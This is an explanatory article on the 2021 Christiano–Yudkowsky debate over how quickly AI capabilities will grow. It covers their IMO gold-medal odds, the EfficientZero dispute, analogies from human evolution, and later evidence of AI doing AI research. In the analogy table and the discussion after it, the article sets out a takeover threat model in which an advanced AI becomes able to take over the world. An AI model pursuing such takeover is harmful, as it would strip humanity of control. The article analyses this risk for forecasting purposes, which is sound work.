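# Christiano and Yudkowsky's AI prediction dialogue and their IMO gold bet

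## Two views of AI progress and the first attempts to test them

The Christiano–Yudkowsky dialogue is a written argument from late 2021 about whether AI improves in steady steps that a careful observer can extrapolate or in jumps that surprise nearly everyone. Paul Christiano defended steady progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the possibility of jumps. Both men regard advanced AI as a serious danger to humanity, so the question mattered largely because it affected how much warning people would get. While looking for events they would predict differently, they also put odds on an AI reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

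Christiano had been one of OpenAI's leading researchers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and in 2021 he was setting up a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had been writing about the risk from superhuman AI for about two decades. He had already debated the same question in 2008 with Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual AI revolution. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of the later debate, the blogger Scott Alexander presents Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side.

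The dialogue is part of the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* describes these as chatroom logs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's. The most relevant log, *Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence*, contains chats from 3 to 5 November 2021 and follow-up messages up to 27 November. It appeared on the forum LessWrong in February 2022. Rohin Shah, Beth Barnes, Richard Ngo and Holden Karnofsky, who also work on AI risk, joined in.

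The IMO odds come from a comment thread under an earlier log of Yudkowsky and Christiano discussing Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. When MIRI announced the last of the conversations, it listed the olympiad bet as a separate item.

### What each man expected

The research group AI Impacts describes "takeoff" as AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano wanted a measure of its speed that people could check, so he chose world output. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, by Alexander's figure, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster world growth than anyone alive has seen.

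Christiano expected gradual progress because many people will work on something that is obviously valuable, and when many people are working and much money is at stake, most progress is gradual by most measures. These reasons have little to do with how AI systems work internally. He offered both as claims about what typically happens, and he thought nobody had given a good reason to treat AI as an exception. He said one could have given excellent reasons in advance for treating nuclear weapons as an exception.

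It follows that the line of research leading to transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, will attract many researchers long before such AI arrives. Christiano ranked some fields by how much effort goes into them, with Atari games lowest, language modelling in 2016 in the middle, and language modelling and computer vision in 2021 highest. He thought anything close to transformative AI would receive far more effort than any of these.

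A commenter under the log objected that the prediction depends on how one defines a field. Flight was a fairly crowded field in the Wright brothers' time because people were building balloons and airships, but few were working on heavier-than-air flight. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano could define the field narrowly enough to make it look neglected. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a big field people notice it and invest long before it pulls ahead, so observers can see it catching up. This answers the objection for large industries, but someone must still judge, before the event, which field counts.

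In the same comments, Christiano put the probability of fast takeoff at about 30%, and that of the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20%. He had meant his threshold for fast takeoff to require a sharper acceleration than any in history. When another commenter pointed to estimates of ancient output that contain two such accelerations, around the agricultural revolution, he conceded the mistake, though he doubted the estimates.

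Yudkowsky did not offer a rival curve. He thought the future was mostly unpredictable, with a few rare exceptions, and that the decisive advance need not come from a busy field. He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even a tenth of the effect. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it produced little power in that hour. He could think of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also expected regulators to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so economic output might stay on trend until the very end.

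Yudkowsky based this view on a model of intelligence he drew from human evolution, in which a set of parts does little until enough of them are in place, and then does a great deal. He therefore expected AI capabilities to jump suddenly, while Christiano expected them to increase gradually.

### The EfficientZero dispute

On 19 October Yudkowsky posted a link as an "iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he posted what looked like much stronger evidence for his own view. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from very little experience.

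Their benchmark, Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 moves in each game, or about two hours of play, and the program learns only from the screen and the score. The debaters called these moves frames, though each one spans about four screen images. Researchers express results as a percentage of a human tester's score, with random play at zero. EfficientZero had a mean score of 194% across the games and a median of 109%. DQN, a well-known earlier Atari program, had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data.

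EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. The rewards from only two hours of play carry too little information to train a good model, so Ye and colleagues also trained the program to predict its own internal description of the next screen. They compared this prediction with the description the program computed once the screen appeared, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from on each move instead of one or two. They also had it predict the total reward over a stretch of play, because the exact moment of a reward is hard to guess, and used the learned model to correct estimates based on out-of-date experience.

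In his first message, on 3 November, Yudkowsky described the result as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He saw a large gain in the part of the field he considered most AGI-like, where he believed DeepMind had made a serious effort. He added that he could not work out how much data MuZero would have needed to do as well.

Shah considered the scores, which were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best, big but "not crazy". Yudkowsky correctly answered that scores were the wrong unit. Suppose an old method scores 50 after two hours of play and a new one scores 140. The old method would reach 140 in under six hours if it kept improving at a constant rate, but would never reach it if it had levelled off at 60. The ratio of the scores is 2.8 in both cases. Sample efficiency is about how little experience a system needs to reach a given level, so the relevant measure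 is how much more data the old method would need to match the new one. Christiano agreed that this was the place to start.

Nobody had measured how much more play MuZero would need to match EfficientZero. Yudkowsky wrote to the EfficientZero paper's first author, who replied that the runs would take too much time and computing. The best available figure came from the pseudonymous writer gwern (2021), in the forum post *EfficientZero*. Reading from the paper's graph at 200,000 moves, gwern put MuZero at about 50% of human performance and EfficientZero at about 190%. If both were still improving roughly in a straight line, MuZero would need 3.8 times as much play (190/50), or some 760,000 moves. The MuZero in this comparison was already a version that reuses old games to learn from less play. Learning curves tend to flatten, so the true multiple was probably higher, as Christiano suspected.

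Even so, 4x was far less than Yudkowsky had first imagined, and Christiano compared it with the benchmark's short history. He guessed that the best method had improved about 4x in one year and 2x in the next, before this latest 4x. The previous record on this task belonged to SPR rather than MuZero. SPR, a method from a smaller academic group, predicted the game more cleverly than MuZero but did not search ahead. Combining the two methods was an obvious thing to try, and Christiano thought it would have beaten the record without any further ideas. The improvement would have surprised him more if DeepMind had already tried hard at the same goal and failed. In that case, he might have given a rival project of similar size only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress.

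Ngo objected that DeepMind seemed to regard both sample efficiency and Atari as steps towards AGI, so if it had neglected the problem, that counted against a theory in which people work hard on whatever leads to AGI. Christiano doubted that DeepMind cared much about learning Atari in two hours, and thought there was about a 50% chance that it shared his low opinion of the benchmark. Barnes then asked a friend at DeepMind, who said it had tried the main trick before it was concerned with data efficiency, found that it did not help, and ignored it for a while.

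Yudkowsky replied that if a large jump is excusable because few people were working on the problem, then the step into AGI might also come from an area where few people were working. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on the decisive research being in the mainstream. Christiano said it depended on something like that. He estimated that sample-efficient Atari was at least a thousand times further from the mainstream than anything near transformative AI would be, and said he would be truly surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

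On 5 November Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky had not dropped the point once the estimated gain fell to 4x, in line with earlier years. Karnofsky had taken him to be claiming a gain of one or more orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his own fault. He had at first thought the gain was 10x to 100x, he said, and a gain of 4x over two years was ordinary for software and did not challenge Christiano's view. But he added that the innovation that matters might look like a 20% improvement on paper, and matter because it turns some necessary step from impossible into merely expensive. This makes his view harder to test on benchmarks.

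On 26 November Christiano asked for credit because the gain had turned out smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind had published similar results days later, and DeepMind had evidently not cared much about the Atari measure. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these things had happened, so he ought to get credit when two or more did. Yudkowsky agreed, telling him "you win a Bayes point". Under Bayes's rule, a forecaster gains weight relative to a rival by having given a higher probability to what happened. Christiano's model implied that a jump of the size Yudkowsky first imagined should not happen, and it mostly had not, whereas Yudkowsky's model allowed such a jump without requiring one.

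He attached the condition that Christiano would gain a little credit most of the time and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two, because most weeks are dull even in a world of sudden jumps. As a hypothetical example, if Christiano gives a dull year in some field a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 80%, a dull year shifts the odds between them by a factor of 9/8 in Christiano's favor. A jump, which Christiano gives 10% and Yudkowsky gives 20%, shifts the odds by a factor of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, so Christiano needs about six dull years to make up for it.

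The point he won in November was small. It depended on a value read from a graph, and beforehand he had given at most even odds that DeepMind cared about the task. He agreed that the result was not a big update and that the size of the gain was still unsettled.

### Forecasts for 2024

Christiano kept asking for questions about the future, and on 4 November Yudkowsky gave him a few. Christiano answered them off the cuff. He warned that his translation forecast would be easy to beat, and said he did not know whether his self-driving odds made sense.

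One question was whether Yudkowsky could, in 2024, hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median forecast was real-time text translation about as good as an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought it would probably work for speech too, with more delay and at a higher cost, but would not be a standard part of video calls. He guessed that Google would have a fairly large lead and would offer most of the service for free. He expected the method to be dull, with developers training a big language model and then refining it on good translations.

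He was right about the method. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi and colleagues (2024) describe a contest across 11 language pairs, in which professional annotators judged eight large language models and four online translation services alongside the entrants' own systems. They write in the subtitle that the era of language models has arrived but translation is "not solved yet". The contest scored finished translations, so it did not test live conversation. In May 2024 OpenAI had shown GPT-4o interpreting aloud between English and Italian, which fits Christiano's median, but a company's demonstration is weak evidence of everyday quality. Yudkowsky also thought good translation was within reach, though he expected it might earn little, so the outcome does not favour either man.

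The questions about self-driving cars produced numerical forecasts. Christiano gave Tesla a one-third chance of having full self-driving in 2024, and thought the company would probably be worth more than $3 trillion if it did. If Tesla succeeded, he saw a two-thirds chance that Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, would also have launched in many cities. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of having reached about half of big US cities.

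Tesla had not achieved this by the end of 2024, when its Full Self-Driving feature still required a driver to supervise it and the company was worth about $1.3 trillion. Waymo (2024) reported more than 150,000 trips a week and over 4 million driverless rides that year, in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with early riders in Austin. It had a working business in a few cities but was far short of half. Christiano's numbers imply a probability of 2/3 × 9/10, or 60%, for this combination, making it the most likely of the outcomes he described. Waymo's plans for 2026 went much further. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) announced early groundwork for ride-hailing in more than 20 additional cities, including Tokyo and London.

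Christiano's forecasts were reasonably accurate, but they cannot be used to judge between his view and Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky asked the questions and gave no odds of his own.

### Why they could not find an event to bet on

Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to point to a future event, he was told that the present world was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. The complaint had some merit. Christiano's firmest predictions concerned crowded, valuable fields close to transformative AI, and in 2021 no such field existed. Asked how surprised he would be if one company released excellent machine translation in 2022, he said he would first need to know how much Google spent on translation and earned from it. He found it quite plausible that a team of ten could beat Google Translate. A big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would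 seriously challenge his view, but he wanted figures for "big" and "uncrowded" before going further.

Yudkowsky asked why smooth trends on other unprofitable benchmarks should count in Christiano's favour if EfficientZero did not count because nobody was making money from Atari. Christiano answered that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance than argue over results afterwards.

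Christiano did not accept that the two were equally unable to propose bets. He offered to bet on language-model benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robots, translation, or which laboratory would be first to some goal, and he expected to do better than Yudkowsky in practically any category they could specify. Yudkowsky had less to offer, because someone who thinks the future is mostly unpredictable spreads his probability widely, and in an ordinary year his best guess is much the same as anyone else's. Yudkowsky said that boring predictions are often good ones. The two views differ mainly in how much probability they give to rare events, and a few questions about the next three years are unlikely to cover one.

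They also disagreed about what would count as a surprise. Yudkowsky might have claimed an invention as a jump, but Christiano would have seen it as one of many small steps in a smooth trend. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's dull path to good translation could include a clever trick that halved training time, or a new design on the scale of the transformer, the network architecture behind modern language models. Christiano said yes to both. He considered a halving normal for a group at Google that had thought about architectures for a while, and he doubted that the transformer would stand out on a graph of translation quality over time.

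Christiano then asked why Yudkowsky would put perhaps 50% on an outsider's idea overturning the field for transformative AI, but less than 10% for translation. Yudkowsky was not sure this was where they differed. He suggested they try disagreeing about the past, which is concrete and which both could look up, and picked the evolution of human intelligence.

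## The dispute over how human intelligence evolved

Yudkowsky opened by suggesting that the rise of humans looked, at least on the surface, much more like his account of AI than Christiano's. He argued that one "corporation" had won the whole race to general intelligence and had no competitors. Christiano agreed that evolution was closer to Yudkowsky's model in how much the winner took. But he thought humans did have competitors, which were tens of millions of years behind, a reasonable lag for evolution but an enormous one for companies building AI.

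### The argument from cheetahs

Yudkowsky's explanation starts from G, his label for a product that brains make. A species can use G to make other things, but it needs a large pile before it makes anything better than its rivals already have. His example was running speed. A thousand years ago the fastest creatures were still cheetahs and peregrine falcons, because humans can only beat them with machines, and people did not yet have enough G to build those. (He left aside endurance running, which humans are good at.)

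Natural selection has no foresight and cannot copy one species' success into another, so nobody would expect it to have favored humans for what they were becoming. Yudkowsky therefore imagined a modern investor in its place, who can copy competitors and look for predictable returns. More than 10,000 years ago, this investor wants faster animals. He ignores humans because they are not the fastest runners, and puts his money into better muscles and tendons for cheetahs. If he envies another species, it is the falcon. His choice looks right until very late, when people start building cars.

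An investor in AI could make the same mistake. The research that leads to AGI might not yet have enough G to produce a profitable robot, so the money would go to the equivalents of cheetahs. Yudkowsky put factory robots in that group. Spending on them might pay for chips that MuZero also used, but it would not improve MuZero. AI could then become decisive before it looked like a good investment, and the many well-funded competitors in Christiano's account would never appear.

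Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting humans for science. He argued that the gap between chimpanzees and humans in scientific ability is therefore weak evidence about AI, because developers can measure how well a system does research and train it to do better. A partial ability to do research would be useful, and people would see it early.

He also pointed out that firms, unlike species, can raise large sums and hire many people to work on similar projects, and he expected these large coalitions to beat small ones systematically. He guessed that a year of progress in AI software was worth about as much as a doubling of hardware, so a rival with twice the hardware could match a small team that was a year ahead in software.

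Yudkowsky answered that small software teams had often beaten big corporations between 1980 and 2000, which he thought Christiano's model ruled out. He blamed regulation for most of the change since then. Christiano did not argue about the history and said he would rather make predictions. The example applies less well to AI, because a small team could write a good word processor on a desktop computer but cannot train a leading AI model on one.

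### Where the analogy breaks

Christiano said he could not tell what was supposed to correspond to what in the analogy between human evolution and AI development, so he and Yudkowsky wrote it out. They used H(1), H(2) and so on for successive human ancestors, and AGI(1), AGI(2) and so on for successive AI systems.

| In evolution | In AI |
|---|---|
| Natural selection makes cheetahs faster | People tinker with robots to make them more profitable |
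| Natural selection makes human ancestors smarter, from H(1) to H(n) | People build more powerful systems, from AGI(1) to AGI(n) |
| Early humans are too slow to be worth copying | Early AGIs are poor robots, so robot-makers ignore them |
| H(n) builds cars and takes over | AGI(n) makes better robots and can take over the world |
| No counterpart | An AI replaces the people who design better robots |

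They agreed on the first four rows. Yudkowsky said that if AI followed the human pattern exactly, AGI(n) would become able to build more profitable robots one hour before it could take over the world. He added that this was not his median estimate, only what had happened last time.

The last row gives Christiano's objection. The cheetah story is about when humans start to outrun cheetahs, which corresponds to AI working as a better robot. He cared about when AI starts to replace the human designers. *Homo erectus* could not speed up natural selection for its descendants, whereas an AGI could write code and run experiments for its successor. Human evolution had no such stage, so it cannot show how long one would last.

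The central disagreement is over how much time would pass between an AI that greatly speeds up research and one able to take over the world. Christiano's best guess was years. He thought AGI would be mediocre before it was great, and that the mediocre version would be "spectacularly valuable for accelerating R&D". To Yudkowsky, an AI that could replace human designers sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or had already ended.

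In a separate comment thread, Christiano argued that the handover from humans to AI would be gradual. He expected AI to become the main source of AI progress when it drove progress about as fast as humans did, because if it were much faster, it would have become the main source sooner. He expected efficiency to double about once a year with humans alone, about every six months once AI did most of the work, and faster still after that. He thought culture had overtaken biological evolution in the same way, when the two were moving at similar speeds, but Yudkowsky disagreed.

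This reasoning works if AI's contribution passes through every intermediate speed as it grows. In Yudkowsky's model it could skip some, because the parts of general intelligence do little until enough of them are combined. Even so, he allowed that AI progress might start slowly by his standards, with humans still driving it, before it began to compound. Both men could therefore accept a period in which AI helps with research, but they disagreed about how long it would last and how much warning it would give.

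### A human brain in an elephant's body

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view required humans to have been highly successful at many things well before they invented agriculture. He said they had not been, since an unarmed person does badly against a chimpanzee or an elephant. Christiano replied that the elephant wins because of its body. He believed that human brains were far better than other animals' at controlling a body, and that a human brain adapted to a large animal's body would beat that animal without using tools. At first he thought the brain would need a brief period of evolution to adapt, but he then decided that practice would probably be enough.

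The example mattered because it tested whether general intelligence pays off early. Christiano thought that building a brain for science was much the same problem as building one to operate a body. If so, an AI that can do research is closely related to one that can run a factory robot, and this work should earn money and attract investment long before anything decisive happens. If Yudkowsky was right, brains gave humans little advantage until they could make weapons, and AGI might differ from other machine learning in the same way. Yudkowsky wondered whether this was a crux. Christiano thought it had more to do with their disagreement about the nature of AI than the one about smooth progress, but said that a big enough change in his view on the first would also change his view on the second.

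He predicted that most experts on animal intelligence would agree with him about dexterity and movement, and named elephants as one of the closest cases. Neuron counts support treating elephants as a close case. In *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human figure of 86 billion. About 98% of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, a region heavily involved in planning, had 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human's.

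The cortex figures fit Christiano's claim that humans are better at planning movements. The cerebellum figures make it less likely that elephants lack the brains to control their bodies well. Much of the elephant cerebellum may serve the trunk. Neuron counts do not measure skill, so they do not settle who would win the imagined fight.

### Horses, cars and the boundaries of a field

Christiano had remarked in passing that nobody was investing in better cheetahs. In the comments gwern, the writer who had estimated EfficientZero's gain, replied that people had invested in fast animals for thousands of years by breeding horses, because speed was useful in war and trade. Quarter horses now reach about 55 miles per hour, close to a cheetah's 60. Cars and aeroplanes are far faster than both, so anyone who had forecast the future of transport from steady gains in horse breeding would have been badly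 wrong.

Christiano said the point about breeding was mostly a distraction, because he had only meant that natural selection does not behave like a human investor. He agreed that a faster-improving technology often overtakes an older one, but said that cars had replaced horses slowly and that many bad cars came before the good ones. The dates support him, since Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886 and the number of horses in the United States kept rising until the 1910s.

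Another commenter thought the poor quality of early cars supported gwern's argument, because they attracted little money and so left more room for rapid improvement once investors switched. The commenter added that such inventions can have most of the impact even if they are rare. Christiano found it implausible that more than 30% of progress comes from ideas that leap past the competition. For algorithms that people care about, he guessed about 10%, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both could be right, because Christiano was estimating shares of progress rather than impact.

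Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, had objected in a comment that a defender of Christiano could redraw a field's boundaries after a surprise. Someone replied that narrow fields naturally progress in jumps, which average out across a broad field. Kosoy accepted this but asked how to weight the average. The Manhattan Project might be a small jump when averaged over all military technology, yet its narrow part of the field had an outsized effect.

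Kosoy also expected a new idea to start as only a slight improvement, and to change the slope of a trend rather than its level. Extrapolation would then work well only until the next such idea arrived. Christiano again answered that observers in a big field would see the new approach catching up. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely to within five.

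### AI's part in AI research in 2025 and 2026

Investors noticed the leading approach to AI. Christiano had estimated that language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. Chip sales that year were about $556 billion, which implies $56 million to $556 million for language modelling. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, or an average of $125 billion a year. This fits Christiano's prediction that investment would arrive well before AI became decisive. Yudkowsky's cheetah scenario could now come true only if the decisive step came from a different, neglected line of research.

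AI has also begun to do the work that has no counterpart in evolution. METR, an evaluation group that Barnes founded inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, ran a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* found that more recent models speed them up.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into types. Its model Claude then investigated how staff did each type of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and was at least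 a collaborator in more than 90%, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

Christiano's "mediocre" research AI therefore exists and is valuable. If it counts as greatly speeding up research, the gap has already lasted for months, which rules out the one-hour version of the human story. Yudkowsky could answer that people still supervise all of this work, and that his alarm was about AI replacing them. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months depends on where the graders draw the line between collaborating and leading. If many tasks sit just below that line, steady improvement can push many of them over it at once and look like a jump.

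Even if AI does a large share of the work, progress may not be much faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments. METR (2026) cited staff estimates that AI made them about four times as productive at Anthropic and about twice as productive in one of METR's own studies, but urged caution about both. Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger than the one it had observed to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, guessing that progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast. Even by that estimate, a fourfold gain would not double the pace of progress.

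Public records do not settle the matter either. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the history of seven optimisation problems, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. As of August 2026, it had found no clear acceleration in any of them, although mathematical discoveries and the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up.

The evidence for a sharp change comes from OpenAI's own models. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results of models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026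 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This is the kind of change in slope that Kosoy expected from new ideas, and it happened in one of the best-funded fields in the world. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted it, which counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour. But AI need not be driving the research now. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the jump mainly reflects one company catching up, and is weaker evidence against Christiano's claim about the field as a whole.

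Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026) reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indices show no break matching the one in the loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

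Reinforcement learning may also explain an earlier acceleration at Anthropic. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on one index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may have come from adopting the same technique. If so, a human invention spread between competitors, which is the kind of copying that Yudkowsky said natural selection could not do.

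## How the odds on an IMO gold medal were set and scored

The olympiad forecast came out of an irritable exchange. Yudkowsky had written that readers who accepted essays like Christiano's would get "caught flatfooted" by systems such as GPT-3. Christiano found this condescending and again asked for predictions on the record. He wanted cases where Yudkowsky would give a surprising event a 20% chance and he would give it 5%. If five such events failed to happen, Christiano would get a point. Those five failures would shift the odds towards him by a factor of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4.

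He then listed some of his own forecasts, including that he expected powerful AI to learn mostly by imitating people over short stretches of work. He contrasted this with theorem-proving, in which a program searches for mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky replied that he might be more optimistic than him about theorem-proving, at least as a source of amazing demonstrations that earned no money. He asked what theorem-proving programs would be unable to do within five years.

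### From "more than 5 years away" to 8%

Christiano mentioned the IMO Grand Challenge, a public proposal to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the olympiad, and thought it was "significantly more than 5 years away". He drew roughly straight lines through results like those of GPT-f, an early OpenAI theorem prover. His median guess was that in five years automated solvers would manage 10% of the olympiad's shortlist problems, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities, which computers can often handle by calculation.

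Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised to see shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and an AI winning IMO gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%, perhaps less. He asked Yudkowsky for a number too, because if it was only 2%, they should find a more probable event to argue about.

Yudkowsky gave his number in another branch of the thread, after a commenter mentioned a forecast on the site Metaculus. Users there gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied with at least 16%. He had doubled the Metaculus figure, and he said he would have to look into things before going higher. His question was also easier, because he was forecasting only that the technical capability would exist, while Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires the developers to publish the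 AI, as the Grand Challenge does. Some of the gap between 8% and 16% could therefore have come from doubts about whether companies would publish, although one commenter guessed that most forecasters had overlooked the condition.

Christiano raised his 2024 figure to perhaps 2% and put his figure for the end of 2025 below 4%, though he had still not looked at any recent problems. He said these odds were for gold in particular. He would not be surprised to see AI solve 20 to 40% of the problems if someone made a fairly serious effort, but he remembered gold as usually requiring five out of six.

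He then went through ten past olympiads, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. The gold cutoff changes from year to year, and he found that he had badly underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold.

| Christiano's verdict | Olympiads | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 2011, 2015 | Gold allowed two misses, and at least one of the hardest problems might yield to brute force |
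| Tough but possible | 2012, 2017, 2018, 2019 | Some problems looked very hard, but gold allowed one or two misses |
| Unlikely | 2013, 2014, 2016, 2020 | Gold allowed only one miss, and the program would probably fail on more than one problem |

This was much easier than Christiano had expected. A lab could also try every year until it got a favorable exam. He thought a serious attempt by DeepMind or OpenAI had a reasonable chance of a bronze medal, and the publicity might then lead to a bigger effort. He wrote "I deserve to lose some points" about his earlier estimate of 4%, and admitted that higher estimates from people around him had also influenced him. He settled on an 8% chance of a gold medal at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

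### The hardest-problem claim

Christiano kept the 4% probability but applied it to a different event, that an AI built before one of those four olympiads would solve that olympiad's hardest problem. He hoped this would depend less on which problems happened to be on the exam. He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. Under the rule, the hardest problem is problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. Otherwise it is problem 6.

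Problems 3 and 6 come last on the two days and are usually the hardest. The exceptions make the rule less likely to pick a problem from a subject where a program can often calculate its way to an answer. They make it more likely to pick one from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where a contestant often needs an idea specific to that problem.

Commenters criticized the rule after Christiano restated it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. One pointed out that a machine with the right tool could prove problem 3 of the 2005 olympiad, an inequality, in one line, and would sooner have bet on an AI solving the hardest problem than on one winning gold. Christiano conceded much of this. He guessed that over four contests there was perhaps a 10% chance that the rule would pick an inequality of that kind, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then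 solve it. If somebody made that effort, the chance of success from such problems alone would be 5%, more than his 4%.

A former olympiad silver medallist thought the two probabilities were too close together for the opposite reason. In a year with two geometry problems, a geometry solver would earn 14 of the 42 points. The commenter gave better than even odds that AI would solve the easy combinatorics problems by 2024. A gold medal would then depend on one or two medium problems in algebra or number theory. On the 2015 paper, a specialised program might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the last problem. Christiano called this quite plausible. If the commenter was right, Christiano's 8% was too low because of how olympiads work, regardless of whether AI progress is smooth.

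### Why the odds differed

Neither man had much evidence. Christiano usually forecast by extending trends, but he said a trend that had barely begun could not be extended so far. Few people had invested in theorem-proving, so he thought huge progress was possible once someone spent more and made the easy improvements. He still did not expect that to be enough for gold.

Yudkowsky thought the existing algorithms looked a bit weird, and suspected that the field lacked a key technique as well as money. He was thinking of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. The equivalent for mathematics might already be in one of a thousand papers he had not read, and nobody could predict such an improvement from a graph.

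Yudkowsky worried that Christiano could explain away an early win by saying that the previous models had been small and the field underfunded. Christiano later wrote that low investment limited what the bet could show, but he did so more than three years before the 2025 contest.

Yudkowsky also asked how far ahead anyone can reliably say "not yet", an ability he called "Nope Vision". A sceptic who rules out a milestone every year is right every year except the one in which it happens, and may still be ruling it out two years beforehand. He recalled asking a group of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, choosing Winograd schemas, which are sentences that test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. By Yudkowsky's account, AI mastered them the year after the deadline. He thought people could usually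 rule things out only about two years ahead, and asked whether Christiano expected to realise, more than four years before AI won a gold medal, that it might be four years away.

Christiano said he had no fixed limit, because it depended on how long and robust the trend was. He would become less confident as AI got closer to a medal, and much more confident if spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion and AI was still far off. This answer makes sense for a mature technology, but by his own account theorem-proving had almost no trend. He based his low odds on his sense of how hard the problems were, and he had doubled those odds after spending a few days with old IMO papers.

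Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter argued that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of the trend in predicting text. gwern replied that no one could have used such a trend to predict when a language model would learn to program. Yudkowsky said this was part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano, since smooth trends might underlie abrupt changes in what AI could do. Christiano renewed his offer to predict anything measurable. An olympiad medal suited both of them better than most targets because it has a public pass mark and people care about the feat in itself.

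Another commenter wanted an easier target that Yudkowsky but not Christiano would consider more likely than not. Yudkowsky said it would be extremely hard to find anything that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%.

### Forecasts of economic growth

In a comment on the February post, Yudkowsky stressed that he and Christiano had arrived at the olympiad only after he had named several events he considered more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. They included ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends.

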